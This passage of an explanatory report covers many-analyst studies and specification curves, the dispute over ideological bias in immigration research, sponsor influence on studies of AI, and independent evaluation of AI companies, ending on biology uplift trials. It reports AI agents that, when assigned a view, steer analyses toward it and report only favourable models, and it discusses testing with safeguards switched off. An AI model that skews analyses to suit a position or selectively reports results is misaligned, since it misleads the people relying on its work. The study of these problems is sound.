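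The spread between teams' estimates is a separate source of uncertainty, which finance researchers call the *nonstandard error*. If it is unrelated to the ordinary standard error, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. When each is 1 percentage point, the total is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, so someone who reads only one team's paper should widen its confidence interval by about 40%.

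### Running every specification instead

A single team can do something similar with less effort. It lists the defensible options at each decision, runs the analysis with every combination and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. Researchers call this a *multiverse analysis* and the plot a *specification curve*. In the voting study, three ways of handling missing answers, four sets of adjustments, two exclusion rules and two ways of counting "don't know" would make 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 specifications. The 70 analyses of accuracy prompts described earlier are an example of this approach.

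A specification curve is better than independent teams at showing which choice matters, because one team can change one thing at a time, while independent teams usually differ in a dozen ways at once. But the curve contains only the options its makers thought of, and it gives an analysis that hardly anyone would defend the same weight as one that everyone would. A team can make an unwelcome result look rare by adding near-duplicates of an analysis that produces a welcome one. The usual safeguard is to include only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, a rule that *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) takes from the psychologist Uri Simonsohn and his colleagues. Someone still has to judge which specifications qualify, so in a contested study both opponents should write the list.

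### How far analysts disagree

Four large projects have measured the disagreement between human teams. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) studied red cards in football, Breznau and colleagues (2022) published the immigration study, and Menkveld and colleagues (2024) ran the largest project, in finance. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025) studied a US programme that gave work permits to some immigrants who had arrived as children.

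| Question | Teams | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? | 29 | 20 teams found significantly more and nine found no significant difference. Odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93. |
| Does immigration reduce support for the welfare state? | 73 | About 25% of estimates were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive and 58% neither. |
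| How did a financial market change over time (six hypotheses)? | 164 | The spread between teams was about as large as the standard error. |
| Did the work-permit programme raise full-time employment? | 146 | The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that referees treated both groups alike, so the median team's estimate of 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for darker-skinned players. Most of the football teams agreed on the direction of the effect but not its size, while the immigration teams disagreed on the direction too. In the football study, neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor other analysts' ratings of their methods explained why the estimates varied.

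Huntington-Klein and colleagues went further than the others by having every team do the task three times. Teams had few constraints in the first round. In the second, they all had to use the same research design, and the range containing the middle half of the estimates grew slightly, from 3.1 points to 4.0, largely because some teams didn't follow the instructions properly. In the third, they also received data that the organisers had already cleaned, and the range shrank to 2.4 points. Decisions about whom to count and how to code them, which papers often cover in a sentence, therefore caused a good deal of the disagreement, but about three-quarters of the original spread remained. Standardised data can also hide a disagreement without resolving it, because if the organisers cleaned the data badly, all 146 teams inherit the mistake, so it is worth running the study both with and without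 pre-cleaned data.

Other projects have checked how much published results depend on who analyzes the data. In 2026, a companion to the *Nature* project on replication gave the data behind each of 100 published claims to at least five analysts. Only 34% of the reanalyses came very close to the original effect size, but 74% reached the same conclusion, 24% found no clear effect and 2% found the opposite. Douglas Campbell, Abel Brodeur and colleagues took 17 non-experimental papers from a leading economics journal and ran alternative analyses that expert reviewers rated at least as valid as the originals. On average, 51% of the alternatives were statistically significant, ranging from 0% to 93% across papers, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025). Economists the team surveyed expected the papers to be more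 robust than this, but they could predict which would be the most robust.

A check of 110 recent articles in economics and political science found more encouraging results. Of the significant estimates, 72% stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect barely shrank. The articles all came from journals that require authors to share their data and code, which may attract more careful work. The result also seems to depend on who does the checking, since more experienced teams found the articles less robust.

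### A vague question or biased analysts?

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the football data in 2021 and argued that the teams had disagreed mainly because the organisers' question was unclear, rather than because researchers find what they want. The question "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could mean whether these players get more cards overall, or whether they get more cards for the same behaviour. A team that adjusts for a player's position is closer to answering the second question, because defenders commit more fouls than strikers. Once Auspurg and Brüderl fixed the exact quantity to estimate, the results fell within a narrow range.

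Gao and Xiao asked AI analysts whether trading in a fund had grown from 2015 to 2024. Those who measured trading in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those who counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both can be true because the share price rose. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation in the answers, so the analysts hardly disagreed about the facts.

But vagueness explains only part of the spread. On another of their questions, about how efficient the market was, analysts who chose the same type of measure got opposite signs depending on whether they counted negative values as positive when computing it. The economists still disagreed after the organisers gave them both a design and clean data. A defender of many-analyst studies could add that published claims are often as vague as the organisers' questions, so the spread shows how little a reader can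 infer from the headline of a typical paper.

When reporting the results, organisers should respond to Auspurg and Brüderl's criticism by sorting the teams by the quantity each one estimated and treating only the spread within each group as disagreement. The voting study should need little of this sorting, because the sentence with a blank specifies in advance which quantity to estimate.

Beliefs can affect results even when everyone answers the same question in the same way. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, gave job applicants a programming task in which a simple mistake produced an expected result for some, chosen at random, and an unexpected result for others. Applicants were 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected, so the errors that remained were biased toward expected results without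 anyone needing to be dishonest.

### The dispute over immigration research

In 2022, Breznau and his co-organisers concluded that researchers' characteristics, including their views on immigration, did not explain the results. In January 2026, Breznau and George Borjas, a Harvard economist known for research on the costs of immigration, published the opposite conclusion. They used 1,253 models from 158 researchers in 71 teams.

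Borjas and Breznau classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members gave one of the two most liberal answers on immigration law. Few researchers wanted tougher laws, so one member who did was usually enough for a team to be classed as anti-immigration. An estimate of 0.01 in the table means that when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, support for government welfare programmes also rises by one point.

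| | Anti-immigration (9 teams) | Moderate (31 teams) | Pro-immigration (31 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Difference from moderate teams after adjustments | −0.057 | – | 0.027 |
| Average peer rating (standardised) | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

Adjusting for the teams' size, statistical skill, experience and academic disciplines widened the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085 (p = 0.008). About two-thirds of the adjusted gap came from combinations of five design decisions, such as which countries and years to include and whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by new arrivals each year.

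Borjas and Breznau also gave a sound explanation of why the 2022 paper had missed this. Its main analysis had adjusted for the teams' design decisions, but if views affect results *through* those decisions, adjusting for them removes the effect being tested. This is like testing whether smoking harms people by comparing smokers and non-smokers whose lungs are equally damaged.

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the original paper's numbers but not its conclusion. They objected to how the paper grouped disciplines, constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates. Their most damaging objection concerns *singleton categories*, those with only one member. When a regression adjusts for discipline, it gives each category its own baseline and compares teams only with others in the same category. Suppose only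 one team consists of two economists and a psychologist, and it favours immigration but finds a strongly negative effect. If the model has a separate category for that combination, it sets the baseline at whatever this team found. The model then fits the team's result perfectly, so the team has no influence on the estimated effect of ideology, although it is a clear counterexample.

According to Auspurg and Brüderl, the paper's categories removed four teams in this way, which had produced 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they regrouped the disciplines to include these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also became indistinguishable from zero when they used the outcome and weights from the 2022 paper.

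They also objected that the effect shows up clearly only after the adjustment for discipline. This pattern, in which an adjustment reveals a relationship that was weak or absent in the raw data, is called *suppression*. It can be genuine, as these invented figures show:

| Average estimate | Pro-immigration teams | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sociologists | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Political scientists | 0.06 | 0.02 |

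Within each discipline, the pro-immigration teams' estimates are 0.04 higher. But if three-quarters of the pro-immigration teams are sociologists, and only a quarter of the others are, both groups average zero, and someone who ignored discipline would miss a real pattern. With 71 teams and many ways to group disciplines, though, some groupings will produce a pattern like this by chance, so researchers need a reason to expect it. Borjas and Breznau argue that training shapes people's politics and their methods. This justifies looking at discipline, but it doesn't explain why ignoring discipline should hide the effect of ideology rather than exaggerate it.

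*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that describes the comment in detail, reports that Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 specifications. Ideology had no significant effect in 81 of them. The exceptions were the original paper's preferred model and two close variants.

Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the claim of a coding error was "simply false", that nothing in the comment warranted a correction, and that their paper had acknowledged its small sample. Their objection to the word "error" has some merit, since the supplement lists the categories and reports similar results when the model uses only the lead author's discipline. But the grouping still drops four counterexamples without disclosure, which is a problem even if nobody made a mistake.

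Both sides ran specification curves on the same data. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 models and found a significant effect in 88% of them, compared with 4% for Auspurg and Brüderl. The results differ partly because Borjas and Breznau counted any effect with p < 0.10 as significant, but most of the difference must come from which models each side considered reasonable. Most of the 883 models appear to include the disputed adjustment for discipline, so they repeat one contested choice hundreds of times. The 81 null results aren't 81 separate pieces of evidence either, since they all come from the same 71 teams.

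In *The new rule in economics*, Andrew Gelman, the statistician who commented on the Protzko retraction, made fun of the paper for giving its first significance star at p < 0.10 and of the reply for loosening the threshold to p < 0.20. Some of his readers pointed out that 0.10 is normal in economics. Gelman argued more seriously that the data are noisy, and that the researchers would do better to say so than to move the threshold.

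Commentators reacted much as their politics would predict. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities, had welcomed the original paper as substantial evidence for adversarial collaboration. Smith (2026), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, treated the comment as a complete refutation of the paper and accused Borjas of wanting to conclude that immigration is bad.

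Neither side disputes that competent teams got opposite answers from the same data, or that combinations of design choices had a lot to do with it. The evidence is too weak to show whether the teams' politics influenced those choices. Even in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.02 to 0.15, and it could hardly be narrower with only nine anti-immigration teams. It also isn't obvious which result each camp would have wanted. As one reader of the blog post observed, some libertarians like immigration because they think it weakens support for the welfare state.

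### When most of the teams lean one way

The average of many teams' results is neutral only if the teams' biases cancel out, though people often treat it as neutral anyway. Volunteers are unlikely to have balanced views. Nearly half of the immigration researchers strongly supported relaxing the law, while fewer than 8% wanted it tougher. A few more may have wanted it tougher but been reluctant to admit an unpopular view, because they knew the organisers would see their answers.

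Suppose the true effect is zero, the moderate teams' estimates average zero, and every other team's estimate is off by 0.03 in the direction its members favour. If 31 of the 71 teams are pro-immigration and nine are anti-immigration, the overall average is (31 × 0.03 − 9 × 0.03) ÷ 71, or about 0.009. Recruiting 710 teams from the same pool would produce the same wrong answer and make it look more authoritative.

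Giving each camp equal weight cancels out their biases only if those biases are equally strong. In Borjas and Breznau's adjusted figures, the pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.027 above the moderates' and the anti-immigration teams' were 0.057 below, so weighting the two camps equally would give a result 0.015 below the moderates'. The moderates aren't a safe standard either. They got the best peer ratings, but as Borjas and Breznau admit, this may only mean that they stayed closest to the conventional analysis, which could itself be wrong.

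Organisers should deliberately recruit analysts from the smaller political camp, have an outsider hold the analysts' answers about their politics, and publish each camp's estimates separately. If both camps find that a chatbot shifted votes by about 3 points, a skeptic has little left to object to. If one camp finds 5 and the other finds 1, an overall average of 4 would mostly reflect which camp had more volunteers.

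### AI agents as the analysts

Many-analyst studies that use human researchers are slow and expensive. The finance project took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work. In 2026 several teams tried giving the analysis to AI agents, which can write code, run it and draft a report without help.

Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude models, six hypotheses modelled on the finance project. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents disagreed over much the same choices as people do, but within a narrower range. All 150 fitted the same basic kind of trend, though the instructions may have encouraged this, while 58% of the human teams had used a different approach that no agent tried. Choices also differed by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Sonnet chose one family of measures, and every agent running the larger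 Opus model chose another. When the researchers repeated the first stage with 35 agents running OpenAI models, 34 of them measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A thousand runs of one model are therefore more like repeated attempts by one analyst than the work of a thousand analysts.

The agents then read other agents' reviews of their work. Many changed their methods, but the spread stayed almost the same, whereas feedback had narrowed the spread among the human finance teams. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports did produce agreement. On trading volume, though, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The agents seem to have copied methods without judging which was better, so they should work without seeing one another's results.

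Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, assigned beliefs to their analysts, which researchers can't do with people. They gave Claude agents the immigration data, a short paragraph stating a view for or against immigration, and an instruction to be rigorous. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing views started with nearly identical results, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next. They then widened the gap by reporting models that suited their views. When simple models showed a negative effect, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and looked for a better model.

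The final gap between the camps was 0.020. It was still 0.008 when the researchers scrambled the data so that there was nothing to find. Specifying the exact quantity to estimate didn't remove the gap either, which counts against vagueness as the whole explanation. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses across the immigration question and three others. Panels of three human experts reviewed a sample of 40 analyses, and for 31 of them, most of the panel saw no major error. The experts often disagreed with one another, so these results don't establish that the analyses were sound, but they do suggest that ordinary peer review would not catch the problem.

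Miao and colleagues say that their agents reproduced 72% of the ideological gap among human researchers. But that gap comes from the data that Borjas, Breznau and their critics are arguing about, so the percentage means little. The experiment shows that a belief *can* steer a competent analysis to a chosen side without any visible error, but not that this happened with human researchers. An agent told that it holds a belief may also just be role-playing.

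*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which included the football data, also found that changing the model or its assigned persona shifted the conclusions, even among analyses that an AI auditor had approved. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) found that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from that study didn't fit the fixed list of options its researchers had drawn up, and that one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a specification curve, which covers only the options researchers list. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a model can give different results when it runs the same task twice with the same settings, and recommends many runs on models from at least two companies.

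A run in the immigration experiment cost about $1.68, so anyone can now buy a hundred defensible analyses for less than $200 and publish the one they like. But a critic can buy the same hundred and show where the published result falls among them. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the *m-value*, roughly the share of sound analyses whose result would be at least as extreme as the reported one. When they scored the human analysts' immigration estimates, 13.5% were in the most extreme 5%. That could be a sign of selective reporting, but AI agents explore a narrower range than people do, so some honest human work will look extreme by comparison.

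Gao and Xiao tried a more systematic version on ten published papers. One agent listed the possible choices, another threw out the invalid ones before anyone had seen a result, and others ran and checked the rest. It cost between $28 and $96 a paper. In most of the papers, the effect kept its direction in a large majority of the valid analyses, but the share of analyses in which it also stayed statistically significant ranged from 0% to 78%, depending on the paper. Five of the ten papers contained an assurance of robustness that their own data did not support. The sample was small and only partly random, so these figures shouldn't be taken as typical of the field.

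For now, AI agents are probably most useful before the main study. The two sides can run agents on simulated data to see which analysis choices change the answer, then settle those choices in the analysis plan. They should publish every prompt and every run, because a selective log could hide how much the answer depends on those choices. When the research is about AI itself, skeptics will also reasonably distrust an evaluation of a company's chatbot if that company's own model produced it.

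### Which AI data suit the method

Many-analyst studies are most useful for rich data that need interpretation, such as chat transcripts. Analysts asked whether chatbots persuade people with facts or with flattery would have to decide what counts as each and how to separate either one's effect from the effect of a longer conversation.

Analysts also have many choices in how they score ratings of models' answers. Suppose a model gets 100 political requests and refuses 30, and raters judge that 40 of its answers lean left and 30 lean right. If an analyst leaves out the refusals, the model looks left-leaning. But suppose 25 of the refusals were to requests from the left and 5 were to requests from the right. If an analyst counts each refusal as a tilt against the person asking, the score becomes 45 left and 55 right, and the model looks right-leaning. It would be useful to know how many independent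 teams would pick each rule, and whether their choices followed their politics.

If a persuasion experiment assigned people at random and named one primary outcome, different teams should get nearly the same answer for the average effect, so a quick check by two or three outsiders is enough. Teams will disagree more about who was most persuadable, how to treat people who dropped out, or how to pool 20 experiments that measured different things.

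The method would add almost nothing to the main result of the biology trial, because so few people finished the core tasks. People disagree about whether those tasks resemble making a weapon, and more analyses would not settle that because they would all use data from the same tasks. The records of how participants used the chatbots would suit the method better, though organisers would have to remove anything hazardous first.

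The method can also be impossible to use if the data can't be shared. Transcripts contain private information, so researchers need either participants' consent to sharing, obtained before the study starts, or a secure system that runs outside teams' code and returns only the results. When an AI company supplies the data, the organisers also need to know how it selected them. If the company shared only a subset that favours it, many independent teams may well reach the same wrong conclusion.

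## Keeping funders and AI companies from controlling the result

An AI company can shape a study before any analyst sees the data. It holds the models and usage records, pays for much of the research, and decides which outsiders get access. Because the company may gain from either answer, readers can't tell which way to adjust its results, so researchers have to limit its influence.

### What sponsors do to results in medicine

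Most of the evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device trials sponsored by the manufacturer with trials that weren't. The sponsored trials favoured the product 27% more often (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). Standard checks of trial quality didn't explain the difference, which probably comes from choices those checks miss, such as testing a drug against too low a dose of its competitor.

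In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that directly compared different companies' newer antipsychotics. Manufacturers sponsored most of them, and the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of cases. The same drug could do better than a competitor in its maker's trials but worse in the competitor's, which doesn't fit the innocent explanation that companies pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work.

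Sponsors can also control research through contracts. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues read the protocols of 44 industry trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In half of them, the company owned the data, had the right to approve the article, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these terms.

But company money doesn't guarantee a favourable result. The registered heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin examined rarely found a benefit, even though drug companies supported nearly all of them.

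### The 2020 election study at Meta

The closest precedent for studying an AI company's product with the company's help is a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led a team of 17 academics who worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the academics insisted from the start on being free to publish whatever they found. Velasco Rivera (2023), in *On-Platform Experimental Research on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 Election*, counted more than a dozen preregistered designs.

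The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, did 41 interviews and read the project's emails and drafts. He explained who had controlled which parts of the project when Hendrix (2023) interviewed him for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
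| Money | Meta paid for the study. The academics took nothing from it. |
| Design | The academics, but Meta would not build new features for them to test. |
| Raw data on users | Meta. The academics checked code and watched analyses by screen share. |
| Choice of methods and interpretation | The academics, after much argument with Meta's researchers. |
| Order of the papers | Both sides, with Meta guiding the choice. |
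| Publication | The academics, unless Meta raised a privacy or legal objection. |

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. For three of them, the team changed what some users saw for about three months by putting posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts, or cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third. None of these changes measurably reduced political polarisation, and removing reshared posts left people knowing less about politics. The fourth paper described what people saw on Facebook and, according to Times Higher Education, revealed significant ideological segregation in political news.

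Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that "key features of Meta's platforms alone" cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press called this "aggressive spin" and reported that the academics disagreed with it. *Science* also objected, and Wagner thought the objection was right. An experiment that changes a few people's feeds for three months can't show how a decade of social media has affected a country. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected.

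The order of publication was a subtler problem. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. The first headlines therefore largely cleared Facebook. Wagner points out that this order also made sense because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal.

Wagner was equally unsure what to make of a dispute over data. One group of academics asked Meta for records of who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, and that another team had a different kind of network data. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. That could explain what happened, but it could also have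 been a misunderstanding.

Wagner concluded that the research was trustworthy but that the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", was not a model for others. One of his reasons was that the academics could refuse Meta's money because their universities could pay for research assistants and a public relations firm, which researchers in many countries could not afford.

### The dispute over the algorithm

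In September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues published a more damaging criticism, a letter in *Science* about the chronological-feed experiment. The experiment had run through a period around the election when Meta made 63 emergency changes to its systems, some of them meant to suppress posts from untrustworthy sources. Those changes may have affected the finding that people who switched to a chronological feed saw more of these posts, which had seemed to show that Facebook's algorithm protects users from them.

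Suppose 8 in every 1,000 posts in a chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources. The ordinary algorithm raises that to 10, and the emergency version lowers it to 6. An experiment run during the emergency would find that the algorithm cuts untrustworthy posts by a quarter, even though it increases them by a quarter in normal times. Random assignment keeps the two groups comparable, but it doesn't stop the company from changing what the comparison group receives.

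The original paper had warned that the results might have been different outside an election campaign or with another ranking system, and Meta had publicly acknowledged that it was taking emergency measures. Still, readers of the paper could not tell how much those measures had affected the result. Munger, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, thinks the problem is deeper, because platforms change too fast for anyone to replicate such studies. He would rather have regulators force platforms to measure and disclose their own effects. But the company would still be doing the measuring, and someone would need to check it.

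### Paying for the study

Pooled funding gives each company less control over a study. METR's writer, who suggested it for biology trials, notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another company's model is cheap once the participants are there. If five companies pay into a fund for several years and a separate board picks the studies, none of them can end a project by withdrawing. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies the health effects of air pollution, has worked roughly like this since 1980 with money from the US government and car makers. A pool doesn't remove interests that all the companies share, such as avoiding expensive regulation, which is a good reason to include money from outside the industry.

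A government institute could pay for all of the research, but government sponsorship suits work on biology better than work on political bias or elections. An institute can handle hazardous biological details that a university could not, and companies may be more willing to share secrets with it. But governments also have an interest in the results. Few Democrats would trust a study of political bias sponsored by an administration that has issued an order against "woke AI", and Republicans would have had similar doubts about a study sponsored by the previous administration.

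### What the contract should say

Whoever pays, a company that supplies a model or data will want to see the draft. The team can allow that without giving it a veto:

> The company has 20 working days from receiving the draft to ask us to remove personal data or details that would help someone cause serious harm. The arbiter decides any disputed request. We will mark every removal and describe the kind of information removed. The company may not otherwise change, delay or prevent publication.

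The time limit matters because models become obsolete within months, so a delay can be as effective as a veto. Meta's experience suggests three additions: the company should keep a dated log of every change to the product during the study, the academics should choose the order of the papers, and nobody should issue a press statement before publication. The team should also publish the contract.

The clause deliberately leaves out trade secrets. Some companies will refuse to sign it for that reason, but a study of persuasion or political bias rarely needs them, because what the chatbot wrote and how people responded are usually enough evidence. If a study depends on confidential facts about how a company trained its model, the team should expect to lose some of its evidence and should say so before starting.

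### Access to the model and the data

Companies add safeguards to their chatbots, such as refusals and filters, to prevent misuse. A biology trial run with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get, so a finding of no uplift may only mean that the chatbot refused to help. Turning them off measures what someone could get by defeating them. People who fear false reassurance will want the result without safeguards, and people who think the danger is exaggerated may prefer the result with them, so a team that can run both trials should report both.

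If a company runs a model itself, only the company can switch off the model's safeguards, and outsiders have to trust that it has changed nothing else. They can partly test this by asking the versions with and without safeguards the same harmless questions and comparing the answers. Outsiders don't need permission to switch off the safeguards on an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download.

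Data are safer with a third party than with either the company or the researchers. Social Science One, the group whose founders recommended Stroud and Tucker to Meta, had earlier arranged for Facebook to share data with academics. In 2021 Facebook admitted that those data left out about half of its US users, after an Italian researcher noticed that they didn't match figures the company had published elsewhere. An outside custodian with the complete records could have run such checks routinely.

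The Health Effects Institute has played this role. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked fine-particle pollution to earlier deaths, because the government was using it to justify tighter limits. Harvard had promised participants confidentiality and would not give critics the raw data, but it let analysts chosen by the institute examine the data. In 2000, those analysts reported nearly the same results as the original study. That made it much harder to argue that the researchers had miscalculated, but the political fight continued, and in 2013 the Republican chairman of a congressional committee subpoenaed the data.

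### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic's researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI's researchers found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but got more answers wrong.

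A rival company has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, a combination few academics can match. But the two companies may go easy on each other to avoid retaliation, and both have an interest in persuading the public that the industry can police itself. The antipsychotic trials illustrate the opposite danger, that each company designs tests its own product will pass. It would be better for each company to propose half the tests and for an arbiter to run them all on both models. The same arrangement would make companies' own tests for political bias more believable.

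### Why a proof is easier to check

In November 2026 Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography that one of its models had found. Lattice cryptography is a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers, based on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic shared the work with several outside cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later the cryptographers published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

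The main result was a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. As one measure of a lattice's size grows, the attack slows down much less than experts had expected. But the US standards keep that measure fixed and add security in another way. The panel calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. It advised continuing the move to the new codes, at the highest security level each application can support. Someone could therefore fully accept the theorem and still reject the alarming interpretation.

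Outsiders could do this quickly because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. The Record reported in December 2026 that a computer had checked these proofs line by line. A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the summary, but it doesn't matter who paid for the work or what they hoped to find. In the biology trial, by contrast, the evidence is what the participants did in the laboratory. An outsider can recheck the statistics, but has to either trust the team's account of what happened or pay for another trial with new participants and newer chatbots.

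People can accept a result they have a strong motive to resist if they can check it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours later. Qtonic Quantum points out that Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they had longer than 17 hours to consider it.

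The panel's statement also shows the limit of this advantage. Anthropic said it had looked for better attacks using ordinary computers and found none. Nobody can check that claim from a proof, because it depends on how hard the company looked. The panel counted it as meaningful evidence, but urged AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A company that says its chatbot doesn't persuade voters should give the same details.

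Outsiders also need to see the proof. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government but are not publishing their methods, to avoid helping attackers. That precaution is sensible, but it means the public has to trust the companies and the government that the weaknesses exist. Biology has the same problem whenever the full details of a trial would be dangerous to publish.

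### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He also admitted that in the company's own lengthy safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

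By October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment and internal tools, although Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's access was much more limited when it evaluated a model called Claude Mythos 5.1. It had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text before METR approved it (METR, 2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR for that evaluation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess.

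METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which would be unlikely if the company fully controlled its evaluators. In May, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

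Anthropic controlled much of the evidence in METR's 11-week study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Evidence that ambiguous ought to go to many analysts, but almost nobody outside the company can see it.

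On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), told a House of Commons committee that it could not have the unredacted report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote.

All this access is voluntary, so independence again depends on the companies' permission. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes writing outside testing, audits and embedded evaluators into federal law. Much would depend on who chooses the evaluators and who decides what they may publish. Amodei's model is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. That practice has a mixed record. A review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 crisis found that its supervisors had been too deferential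 to the banks.

### What outsiders still cannot check

METR's assessments of Anthropic have been about the dangers of AI research, so they are little help to researchers studying votes or political bias. These researchers can question a chatbot as customers do, but they can't see how often real users ask it for voting advice, what it tells them or whether different users get different versions. They also can't tell how many internal studies a company ran before it published one.

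Researchers can close part of the gap without the company's help by asking users to download their chat histories and share them. These histories show what the chatbot said in ordinary use. The people who agree won't be typical, and they may delete embarrassing conversations first. But the company wouldn't have chosen the sample, and researchers could compare it with any figures the company later released.

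## Testing whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so every study of uplift in biology measures performance on a substitute task. Participants write a plan, answer hard questions at a computer, or do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Much of the argument over the results is about how well performance on these tasks reflects the ability to make a weapon.

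### Written plans

The best-known early studies, both published in January 2024, measured the quality of plans and written answers. Christopher Mouton and colleagues at the research institute RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. The 36 participants ranged from novices to experts, and the judges found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant.

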